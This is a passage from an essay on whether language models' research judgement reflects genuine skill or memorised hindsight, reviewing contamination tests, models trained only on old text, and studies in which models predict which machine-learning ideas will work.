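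A researcher who has tried ten tweaks and seen eight fail has a tiny but unfiltered sample, which would correct the 69% sharply downwards. The two sources complement each other because the literature provides many cases and the researcher's own failures give a sense of the true odds.

Reading the published record does seem to leave scientists too optimistic. The traders in Gordon and colleagues' data expected 63% of the findings to replicate, and 49% did. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers retested 274 published positive claims and confirmed 151 (55.1%). These projects concern false positives in the social sciences rather than unpublished failures in machine learning, but selection for positive results probably contributes to both problems.

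Private memory has its own defects. A researcher who says "we tried that and it doesn't work" may be remembering a bug, or a test on a much smaller network than anyone uses today. Unlike a paper, the memory comes with no code for colleagues to check, and it is lost when the researcher leaves the field. People also probably forget their failures faster than their successes, unless they keep the kind of notebook Schulman recommends.

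A person's record and a language model's therefore differ in content as well as size. The model inherits the gaps in the written record, while the person knows a few hundred cases closely, including the dull ones, and often remembers what went wrong along the way. A laboratory's private logs of failed runs could remove much of this difference if somebody had recorded why each run failed.

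## Can a test tell hindsight about published methods from judgement?

An engineer asks an AI agent to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The agent suggests changing the optimizer, the rule that uses the model's errors to adjust its weights, to one called Muon. The engineer tries it, and training takes about a fifth less time.

Muon's merits have been public since 2024, when it cut the record in the NanoGPT speedrun from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The speedrun is an open competition to train a language model the size of GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Developers have since used Muon on far larger models, including Kimi K2. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the competition's history into a test for AI agents.

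The suggestion is useful to the engineer wherever it came from, but it is hard to treat as evidence of research taste because the agent may have recalled that Muon won.

It may also have had diffuse hindsight, meaning knowledge of an outcome that is spread thinly over many later texts. People built on Muon after it won. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026), which proposes a successor, notes that later speedrun records are so heavily tuned around Muon that it is hard for a rival to get ahead without extensive tuning of its own. A model that has read this code will associate fast training scripts with Muon even if it never saw the announcement. The tuning also works against good new ideas, since an agent's better optimizer might lose because the other settings suit Muon.

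The agent may instead have used judgement. Ordinary updates to a network's weights tend to be dominated by a few directions, and Muon spreads them more evenly across directions. Somebody who knew about this imbalance in the summer of 2024 could have reasoned that a rule like Muon was worth trying, without knowing whether it would work.

Zhao and colleagues' test shows that exposure to the answer does not guarantee a good score. In each of 19 tasks, an agent starts from one record-holder's program and tries to match the next record. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers, so an agent that cut the time on the Muon task from 31.4 to 28.15 minutes would score one half. Models from early 2025 and before may well have been trained on many of the records, yet without hints they recovered less than 20% of the speed-up on average. The best combination of model, search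 method and detailed hints reached 46%. Buggy code was part of the reason for the low scores. Bugs can hide a correctly remembered idea, so a low score is not evidence that the model had no hindsight. Models now program much better, and Zhao and colleagues expected separating memory from generalisation to become more important as scores rose.

An agent that breaks the current record cannot have remembered the faster program, because nobody had published one. It may still have recalled a technique that somebody had used elsewhere. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI research system that lowered the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, a gain of 1.6%, by refining the code that runs on the chips and avoiding repeated calculations. Two earlier AI systems had gained 0.9% and 1.3%. Muon gained 21%, but the program was still slow then and had more room for improvement.

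### Why outputs alone cannot settle it

Economists have a similar problem when they test whether language models can forecast. Many researchers give the models old news and ask what happened next. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) proves that this test cannot work if the model has already seen the outcome.

Their argument applies to Muon. Suppose we want to know whether a model could have predicted in September 2024 that Muon would win. We would need the answer of a twin that went through the same training, but only on text up to that month. We have only the real model, which has read later text, and we can ask it to ignore everything after September 2024. If it says that Muon will win, it may have followed the instruction, and the twin would have said the same, or it may have used what it learned later, and the twin would have said the opposite. If it says that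 Muon will lose, the twin may have agreed, or the real model may be imitating the doubts of the time while the twin would have seen Muon's promise. So we can't tell from the real model's answer which answer the twin would have given.

In statistical terms, the twin's answer is not identified. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because they all test the same weights. Further training to make the model "forget" doesn't help either, because someone who sees only the outputs can't tell whether the training removed the information or only kept it out of the outputs.

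Lopez-Lira and colleagues then showed that the problem arises in practice. GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, gave monthly US unemployment rates with an average error of 0.03 percentage points. When they told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5%, it was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those between 2010 and its real cutoff. After the real cutoff it was right for 40%, though there were only about half a dozen quarters to test.

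Hiding names and dates worked badly too. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the company names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of earnings calls. GPT-4o correctly named the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a transcript that mentioned little more than production delays, a tax change and retail plans. It identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft transcript. Even when a model fails to identify a masked company, it may still recognise the industry or the period and recall what happened, so these tests can detect memory but can't rule it out or prove that the masking worked.

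The proof applies outside economics, to any model that has absorbed the outcomes and any question that somebody might answer differently after learning them. Hindsight could affect a model's choice of the most promising of five changes to a training program, but not its count of the program's layers, because the count doesn't depend on later events. Masking will probably fail for methods as it did for companies, since "an optimizer that evens out the directions of each update" points to Muon almost as clearly as its name.

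It is even harder to tell memory from skill in machine learning. A model that gives the exact closing value of a stock index on a particular day must have memorised it, because nobody can work that out from general principles. But a thoughtful researcher could have reasoned their way to the Muon optimiser, so a model that proposes it may not be relying on memory.

### What one score can hide

Suppose a test asks many questions of the form "which of these two methods trains faster?". Let r be the share of questions whose answers the model recalls, and a its accuracy on the rest. Then

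score = r + (1 − r) × a.

Very different models can have the same score of 0.80.

| Share recalled (r) | Accuracy on the rest (a) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

The model in the top row has good judgement and no hindsight. The model in the bottom row has memorized three in five answers and guesses the rest, with a 50% chance of getting each one right.

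A post-cutoff test seems to solve this. If the model scores 0.60 on tasks published after its training cutoff, where it can't recall anything, then a = 0.6. Rearranging the formula gives

r = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5.

But this assumes that the model's judgement is equally good on old and new tasks. If its judgement has dated (the depreciation of taste), judgement alone may have given it an accuracy of 0.7 on the old tasks. Then r = (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or one third. Lost recall accounts for 10 points of the 20-point drop, and stale judgement for the other 10.

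The same numbers fit a model whose judgement is not out of date. If hints in later code raised its accuracy on the old tasks from 0.6 to 0.7, the formula again gives one third for recall, and the other half of the drop comes from the loss of diffuse hindsight. A third possibility is that the new tasks are harder.

A small post-cutoff test may not detect the drop in accuracy. A model whose true accuracy on new tasks is 60% will get at least 8 out of 10 right about one time in six, and so seem to match its old score of 80%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object to studies that report a large test on old data and add a small one on new data as a check. They argue that new data should be the main analysis if there is enough of it, and that otherwise the comparison can't separate skill from memory.

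### What happened after the cutoff

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into interactive tasks. An agent sees a paper's broad topic and proposes something to investigate. If the proposal isn't close enough to a step the researchers took, the agent gets a hint. If it is, the agent designs a study, sees the results and chooses the next step. At the end, it draws conclusions, which another model compares with the paper's. The best agent scored 0.295 out of 1.

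Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its cutoff than on earlier ones. Cui takes this as a sign that some of their apparent competence came from memory.

That is plausible, but 30 papers divided at a cutoff make two small groups, and developers don't always disclose exact cutoffs. DeepSeek-R1's results make it less likely that the later papers were simply harder. Its cutoff is only a month after that of OpenAI's o3, so the papers must have divided in almost the same way for both models, and R1 should also have scored lower on the later ones if they were harder. However, R1 had less to lose, with an overall score of 0.20 against o3's 0.28. Cui leaves open whether the drop reflects a limit on how well models generalise or missing facts. A model that lacks a year of neuroscience research may reason as well as before and still choose the wrong next experiment.

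Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, found that GPT-4.1 did no worse when the papers used to test it came out after its training data ended in June 2024. Mao gave the model abstracts of astronomy papers published before a chosen date and asked it for the most valuable open questions. Another run of GPT-4.1 then judged whether papers from the following years had answered them. Later papers answered 14.7% of the questions for the dates 2010, 2015 and 2020, and 16.0% for 2024, when the later papers came out after the cutoff.

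This is only weak evidence that the model wasn't relying on hindsight, because it did so little better than a crude method that it had hardly any advantage to lose. In a larger experiment with 125 questions, later papers answered 15% of the model's questions and 11% of those Mao made by taking random old results and asking whether they held up, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 5% of the model's questions named a particular planet or star. Most were broad enough for later papers to touch on them without settling anything. Mao calls this "memorized relevance", meaning that the model's questions resembled the later literature more closely than those of almost any other method but didn't anticipate particular findings.

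Mao also wrote a simple program that searched the old abstracts for pairs that disagreed about the same object, such as one that reported water in a planet's atmosphere and another that found none. GPT-4.1 only phrased each disagreement as a question. Later papers answered 39% of these questions, and in 13% of cases they overturned the claim the question had challenged. The method worked about as well on both sides of the model's cutoff, with 32% of questions answered for 2024 and between 26% and 34% for the earlier dates. A general rule about where to look, applied to old papers, did much better than a model that had read the later ones. Hindsight could still have affected the phrasing, even for 2024, because the abstracts for that date ran from 2019 to 2024 and GPT-4.1 may have read papers from early 2024 that had already settled some of the disagreements.

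The labels in these experiments are noisy. Two people who judged the fates of 90 of the questions agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa = 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The disagreement method still beat the model alone when two other models did the judging. The comparison across the cutoff is weaker because it uses 150 questions from before the cutoff and 50 from after. The data are compatible with a true fall of about ten percentage points.

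Testing the same ideas on models with different training cutoffs avoids the problem that newer ideas may be harder. But those models usually differ in ability too, which could also explain any difference in their results. Another test alters a familiar task so that the well-known method fails, then checks whether the model still recommends it.

### Measuring recall directly

Researchers in finance have tried to measure a model's memory separately from its forecasts. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They then added the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down". The total measures the model's confidence in its recall, from 0 for none to 1 for complete.

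On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Given only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at 0.9999. A study that gave it the news of the loan and counted its answer as a good forecast would be mistaking memory for judgement. The model's average recall was clearly above zero for dates before its cutoff in December 2023 and fell almost to zero right after.

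Gao and colleagues then found that the model's forecasts from news headlines were better where its recall was stronger. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the forecast's link to the next day's return was about a third stronger than usual. On data from 2024, after the cutoff, they could no longer detect the difference. Their test can therefore detect contamination using old data alone, whereas a comparison across the cutoff requires data from after it.

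This test is harder to use on research ideas. A date gives no reason for a share price to rise, so any confident answer must come from memory. A description of an optimizer does give reasons to expect it to work, and a model could reach a confident answer from those reasons without remembering the result. The question could instead name only the record and leave out the method, for instance by asking whether the third speedrun record beat the second by more than 10%. That would detect memory of the competition's results, but it would miss the less direct hindsight that a model gets from training on programs that use Muon.

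### Models that have read only old text

The most thorough remedy is to build something like the imaginary twin, and several groups now do so. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, describes a set of small models trained on Polish texts from 1800 to 1918 and writes that such a model "has no posterior knowledge to suppress". *Introducing talkie* presents a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) trained on English text published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 54 billion tokens (word fragments) from before the First World War.

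It is hard to keep later text out of a corpus of old writing. Old books come with modern library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, and catalogues get dates wrong. Luo and colleagues report that the 1930 model could name the American president in 1936. Even after several rounds of filtering, Kocur's corpus contains 90 documents that are certainly later than its limit, mostly modern translations, though they make up only 0.04% of the text. An automatic filter that removes every mention of a future year would also remove genuine old text, because a book from 1908 may discuss a loan that runs until 1968.

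Teaching such a model to answer questions can also leak later ideas, because developers usually use examples written by modern people or models, whose choice of words can convey those ideas. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted only answers whose words all appeared in the old source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the".

These models are also weak. The one from 1913 answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, where guessing would get about 25%. A modern model with just over half as many parameters got 77%. If the 1913 model fails to propose a good experiment, the reason may be that it can barely reason about science, so a success would be much more informative than a failure.

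Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a version of this test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein arrived at in 1915. Hassabis would count success as proof of artificial general intelligence.

With clean training data, a model could not succeed by recall, and it would not reach Einstein's equations by luck. But whoever chooses 1911 as the cutoff knows what happened next. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and by 1907 he had the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same, so several of the main ingredients would already be available to the model. If the examiner also asks for a new theory of gravity, the request reveals that the problem is worth working on and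 has an answer. Einstein had to judge that for himself. The test would then measure how well a model solves a great problem that somebody with hindsight has picked.

The same difficulty affects a smaller experiment. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model trained on text from before 1900, was then trained by trial and reward to explain why nineteenth-century physics can't account for evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It scored 0.58 on its developer's physics test. But in 1900 this evidence was mixed in with many other puzzles, most of which led nowhere. The developer knew which ones would overturn physics, and selecting them was a large part of the work.

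### Choosing the data with hindsight

Scientists argued about this in the 1980s over a program called BACON. Herbert Simon, the co-author of the chess studies, wrote it with Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow to show that a few simple rules could rediscover scientific laws, including Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit. BACON looks for combinations of measurements that stay constant. If two quantities rise together, it tries dividing one by the other, and if one rises while the other falls, it tries multiplying them.

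One of its tables lists three imaginary planets at distances D of 1, 4 and 9, with periods P of 1, 8 and 27. Both columns rise, so the program computes D/P, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0.33. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P, which is 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these too and gets Kepler's third law, that D³/P² is the same for every planet (here, 1).

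In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer objects that this explains little about how scientists found the laws. BACON's creators admitted making up these figures to fit exactly. A later version found the law from realistic figures for six planets, but it still received only the relevant columns. For the law of how light bends when it enters water, the program's table already contained the sines of the angles, although the discovery was noticing that sines matter. Some of those sines are greater than 1, which is impossible.

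Heeffer also checked what the program could have found in the real historical data. For centuries scholars relied on tables of refraction by the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. As the angle at which light strikes the water goes up in steps of ten degrees, the refracted angle in Ptolemy's table goes up by 7.5 degrees, then 7, then 6.5, and so on. The values are too regular to be raw measurements, so the data that scientists inherited already reflected somebody's theory of how the numbers should behave. They fit a simple quadratic formula perfectly, and a program that looked for such formulas would have found that one instead of the true law.

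People can also find Kepler's law once somebody has prepared the table. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 people the distances and periods of the planets without saying what the numbers were. Four found the law and a fifth came close. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and their reasoning resembled BACON's search. The missing labels made it hard for them to recall the law from school, so this is decent evidence that ordinary problem-solving can take somebody from the right table to the law. But the participants, unlike Kepler, knew that there was a law to find and that it linked these two columns.

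The same goes for a speedrun task built from the competition's history, even for an agent with no knowledge of Muon. The task exists because somebody improved on that program, so its existence shows that an improvement is possible. A researcher working on an unsolved problem has no such assurance, and stopping is often the sensible decision.

### Human experts have hindsight too

Someone might object that all this holds models to a standard that people don't meet. A machine-learning researcher asked today whether Muon was a promising idea in 2024 will also draw on what has happened since. They can't unlearn it, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues' argument about the imaginary twin applies to them too.

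This is correct, and it means that a test on published methods is a poor measure of people's judgement too. The comparison between people and models is still unfair, because a model has read far more of the answers. Suppose a researcher and a model both score 0.80 on such a test. If the researcher recalls 20% of the answers and the model 60%, the formula gives the researcher an accuracy of 0.75 on the rest and the model 0.5, which is no better than chance.

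The objection is stronger when the job is to apply known methods, as in most engineering. An engineer who remembers that Muon works is better at that job than one who has to invent it. On the memory view, good judgement about new ideas also comes largely from remembering old ones, so hindsight isn't a flaw in a model. It only makes the test misleading when somebody uses a high score on old ideas as evidence that the model can choose new ones.

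There is often better evidence for people, because they made choices before the results were in. Schulman stuck with policy gradients while others rushed to Q-learning, and this turned out to be a good decision. Models can build up a similar record if somebody writes down their proposals and waits for the results. Mao has published 200 questions from four methods, fixed in August 2026, and plans to score them against papers that appear between 2027 and 2030.

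## Can a model trained on past results predict which new idea will work?

The most direct test of the memory view is to give a model a record of outcomes and see whether it gets better at judging later ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They described two ideas with the same purpose, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and asked a model which would do better on a set of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare methods.

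Wen and colleagues built the record from papers at leading conferences on language, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. They used a language model to identify the winning method from the results tables and summarise each idea without its results. Papers tend to describe rival methods briefly and sometimes ungenerously, so the model summarised each rival from its own paper. They paired two ideas only if the same paper had tested both, since different papers often use different settings. The winner was the idea that did better on most benchmarks. They dropped ties and any comparison on fewer than three benchmarks.

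This gave them 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they mainly used. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers, and over four rounds of cross-checking the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. The model could search for related papers published before the cutoff. Searching helped only when the model got summaries of full papers, which raised its score on 600 of the test pairs from 42.0% to 53.0%. With abstracts, it scored 38.8%.

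With the search tool but no extra training, GPT-4.1 picked the winner in 51.9% of the test pairs. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the 6,000 older pairs, and its score rose to 77%. It could not have recalled the test results, because one of the two ideas in each pair was not in its training data.

They also tried to teach the model to explain its verdicts. GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning on the training pairs, and they fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. That version scored only 48%, worse than the version trained on verdicts alone. GPT-4.1 was close to guessing at this stage, so much of its reasoning was probably unsound and had reached the right answer by luck.

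### What a guesser would score

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first idea scores zero. A guessing model averages 50% only if it picks the same idea in both orders, for instance by always preferring the one with the shorter name.

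GPT-4.1's 51.9% may therefore understate its skill. If it gave the same answer both ways on 80% of the pairs, it was right on 65% of those, and part of its later gain came from becoming more consistent. The 77% is easier to interpret, because guessing would not produce that score on 1,585 pairs. Sampling error is about two points either way, or somewhat more if several pairs came from the same paper.

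### How the experts did

Wen and colleagues compared their fine-tuned system with 25 researchers on 45 test pairs from five topics in natural language processing, with five researchers for each topic. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%).

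The system's lead of seven pairs is only weak evidence that it is better than the experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 77% for the system and from about 35% to 63% for the experts. If their successes were independent, the system alone would be right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. Two equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The lead is probably real, though, because the system was scored by a harder rule: it had to be right in both orders, while the experts answered only once.

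Wen and colleagues also calculated a "ceiling" for people by keeping only the best expert on each topic, who together got 27 pairs right, or 60.0%. But they used the same answers to identify the best experts, which rewards luck. With nine pairs to a topic, the best of five people tossing coins would get about 69% on average. The experts' agreement was also weak. An individual expert sided with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

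So these experts showed no measurable ability to pick the winning ideas from short descriptions. This counts against the memory view, though the experts may have seen too few results to learn from. A researcher who found out whether three ideas worked each year would need 2,000 years to match the 6,000 training pairs. Researchers also read about other people's results, but they forget most of what they read.

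### Did the model learn to spot the paper's own method?

Researchers mostly publish what worked, so the new method in a typical paper beats its baselines, the existing methods researchers compare it with. They have usually also tuned the new method more carefully than the baselines. Fine-tuning could therefore have taught GPT-4.1 to recognise which idea was the paper's own, or which was newer.

That trick could be worth a lot. Imagine that 70% of the pairs set a paper's own method against a baseline, and that the paper's own method wins 95% of those. A model that always spotted it and tossed coins on everything else would score

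0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.25 ≈ 74%,

which is close to the 77% that the real system achieved.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the system just favored newer ideas by dividing the test pairs into three groups: pairs where the newer idea won, pairs where the older one won, and pairs where the two appeared within three months of each other. A model that always picked the newer idea would get the first group right and the second wrong, but the system's accuracy was similar in all three. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea also made little difference.

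They then had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring ideas with more mathematics, and kept 289 that they could test. On average the system scored 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. Superficial features, or things correlated with them, account for some but not most of its success.

These checks cannot remove the bias from the labels. If researchers tune their own methods harder than their rivals', a model trained on the published winners partly learns how researchers write papers. A cleaner test uses ideas that no one has selected for publication. Wen and colleagues had 35 of these from an earlier study, about half from AI and half from researchers. Experts had implemented each idea, taking 103 hours on average, and compared it with a baseline. The prediction system picked the winner in 21 of the 33 pairs that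 were not ties (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The score should also be compared with the share of new ideas that beat their baselines, because if that share was about two in three, always picking the new idea would have worked equally well.

### Smaller models and other fields

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, repeated the exercise with much smaller, 8-billion-parameter models. They made 11,488 pairs of ideas, taking the outcomes from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods on hundreds of benchmarks. The model had to pick which idea in a pair scored higher on a particular benchmark, and again it had to be right whichever idea was listed first.

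The table shows the share of pairs each model got right on the researchers' own test, on 1,750 pairs from Wen and colleagues, and on 705 pairs from fields other than language, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction.

| Model | Language benchmarks | Wen and colleagues' pairs | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 20.1% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on verdicts only | 77.1% | 63.4% | 45.7% |
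| Qwen3-8B trained to reason first | 71.4% | 67.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 without special training | 61.1% | not tested | 46.0% |

The 77.1% in the first column is weaker evidence than Wen and colleagues' 77% that a model can predict which new ideas will work. Mule and colleagues put no idea in both the training set and the test set, but they drew both sets from the same years. The model therefore learned from results as recent as the ones it had to predict, and Qwen3's pretraining data may have included many of the test papers. That data may also have included some of Wen and colleagues' papers, which start in June 2024, because Qwen3 came out in 2025.

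The 49.1% result for other fields is harder to judge because it's unclear what score guessing would get. Mule and colleagues put it at 25%, which 49.1% clearly beats. But on the language benchmarks, their trained models gave the same answer in both orders for more than 85% of pairs, and if they were as consistent in other fields, guessing would score at least 42%. The test in other fields also included near-ties, which are harder. Some of what the models learned probably transfers, but not much.

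The researchers also had another model reword the winning idea in each pair, and accuracy barely changed, so the trained models were not relying on particular phrases. But most of them seemed to favor newer ideas. On the pairs with the widest gaps in score, all but one were clearly more accurate when the newer idea had won. Mule and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, because later methods usually are better on these benchmarks. One version trained to reason before answering ended up giving very short justifications, such as that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

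### Experiments that nobody had selected

Both studies trained models on published successes. Later studies had AI agents run new experiments and kept the failures, so publication bias could not affect the outcomes.

In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two programs would score higher, using 895 complete programs that agents had written for 26 data-science tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, compared with 50.8% for always choosing the more complex program. The model did better when it also got a written report describing the data, but a report on irrelevant data did not help. So the model used some understanding of how a method suits a dataset, beyond any memory of which methods are generally good.

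In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict scores rather than make a choice. Three models proposed and carried out changes to working solutions for eight old competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Half the proposals aimed to improve the score and half to worsen it in a plausible way. Five models, none specially trained for the task, then predicted the results of the 269 changes that could be analysed.

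Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would go up or down 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea it ranks highest would capture about 70% of the best idea's advantage over an average one. The weakest model, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time. All five models underestimated the large changes.

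One of the competitions was to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum had succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that showed whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, and the real gain was 2.75. Kimi K3 predicted a loss. Somebody who had never heard of the competition could work out that the column would help, since a recorded giver suggests that somebody gave a pizza. But people have discussed these competitions in public for years, so Opus 5.5 may have read about the trick. Opus 5.5 was badly wrong about a proposal to simplify a dog-breed classifier by penalising large weights ten times as heavily. It predicted a loss of 1.29 standard deviations, but the change brought a gain of 1.00.

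A year earlier, Wen and colleagues had found that models not trained for the task could barely beat guessing. The two tasks differ too much to compare directly, since Bansal and colleagues' models saw the actual code and some of the proposals were meant to fail. Still, current models clearly have some ability to predict which ideas will work without being trained for it. TasteVal also tests how well models predict experiments' scores on problems with no published solution.

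More reasoning helped the better models. When Bansal and colleagues raised Opus 5.5 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, its R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49, while the scores of Kimi K3 and another weaker model hardly changed. In Zheng and colleagues' test, DeepSeek scored 61.3% when it reasoned and 55.9% when it answered immediately. These results count against the strong form of the memory view, under which extra reasoning should make no difference.

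### How close the record has to be

How much a record of a past experiment affects a prediction depends on how closely it relates to the question. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put such records into a model's prompt without changing its weights. Each record described a change to a training recipe or similar set-up and gave its measured effect. The model then predicted the effects of changes it had not seen, and the researchers measured the correlation between its ranking of those changes and the true ranking.

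Across five set-ups, giving predictors records from the same set-up raised their average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In one set-up, which used a small language model called OLMo3-100M, the worst of 13 predictors scored 0.64 with records, higher than the 0.62 that the best scored without them. Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for longer, from the lowest setting to the highest, raised its score from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

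For choices within a single set-up, a good record of past results helped far more than extra thought or a better model. This test was about as favourable to the memory view as one could design, because the records and the questions came from the same series of experiments.

Wang and colleagues also tried records from different set-ups, which is closer to what a researcher does with a new problem. For each of five small language models, they gave the predicting language model records from the other four, which raised its average score from 0.63 to 0.73. A simple program that used the same records to find the most similar past changes and average their effects scored 0.36, much worse than the language model with no records.

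A proposed change to the Muon optimiser shows why. The Nanochat set-up already used Muon in its standard recipe, and the change replaced it with a variant. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other set-ups, so the look-up program predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text. The change made Nanochat worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that it would be worse by 0.035. It had learned enough about training recipes to distinguish replacing a good optimiser from switching to one. In terms of the edge-detector example, the program used the wrong kind of similarity to find the nearest case.

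These predictions can already save computing time. When Wang and colleagues had the model pick 3 changes out of 16, giving it records from other set-ups roughly halved the gap between its best pick and the best one available. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (*AI Research Preference Models*, 2026) added a similar judge to a research agent, so that the agent ran only its most promising candidates. The agent's average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the judge could also run small pilot experiments.

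How recent a model's training data is seems to matter too, though the evidence is thinner. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose training cutoff is September 2021, on the same 6,000 pairs, and its score rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Its original training data included nothing about the methods of the following three years, and examples of which idea worked better are little use to a model that doesn't understand the ideas. This is what we would expect if research taste goes out of date. But GPT-3.5 is also a weaker model in general, and Wen and colleagues suspect that both causes contributed.

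Mule and colleagues' results also support this, but not conclusively. Qwen3, a small but much newer model, reached 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs, although some of the papers may have been in its training data. After the same training, Qwen3 scored 77.1% on the language benchmarks, while Llama 3.1, a somewhat older model of the same size, scored only 56.5%. Age can't fully explain this gap, because Llama 3.1 also learned much less than a Qwen model of similar size and age when another team trained both to predict citations.

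### Results and citations are different targets

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) defined scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with lasting impact, and used citations to measure impact. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. They trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more, rewarding correct answers. Training raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%. The model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after those in its training pairs.

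Versions trained only on computer science also got better at judging mathematics and physics papers, and the model improved at predicting conference reviewers' scores and online attention. The gains held when Tong and colleagues compared papers by the same academic or on closely matched topics, so they did not come only from recognising famous names and fashionable subjects. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, which suggests that much of what the training taught is already in the literature that large models are trained on.

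Late in 2025, *TastyBench* had reached the opposite conclusion. It took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning and ranked them by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. It gave models pairs of ideas and asked which to pursue or which had the higher velocity. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally poorly, and longer summaries of the methods did not help much.

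A likely reason for the difference is that the *TastyBench* summaries left out the results, while Tong and colleagues' model read full abstracts, which usually report how well the method worked and often how it compares with its rivals. Predicting a paper's popularity from its results is useful, but it is a different skill from judging an untested idea. When *TastyBench* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro whole introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true one.

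The papers in *TastyBench* were also harder to tell apart because they covered one narrow subject and each already had at least 20 citations. Experts might do no better, because NeurIPS reviewers' quality scores barely predicted the later citations of accepted papers. The models' low scores support *TastyBench*'s conclusion that they did not have superhuman taste, but don't show that their taste was worse than people's.

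A model that predicted citations perfectly would still not be predicting which ideas work. Suppose one method raises accuracy by three points but needs rare hardware, and another raises it by one point and takes two lines of code. Wen and colleagues' labels would rank the first higher, but the second would probably be cited more. Citations also depend on how many people are working on a topic and whether they notice the paper. Tong and colleagues point out that some important papers get few citations at first.

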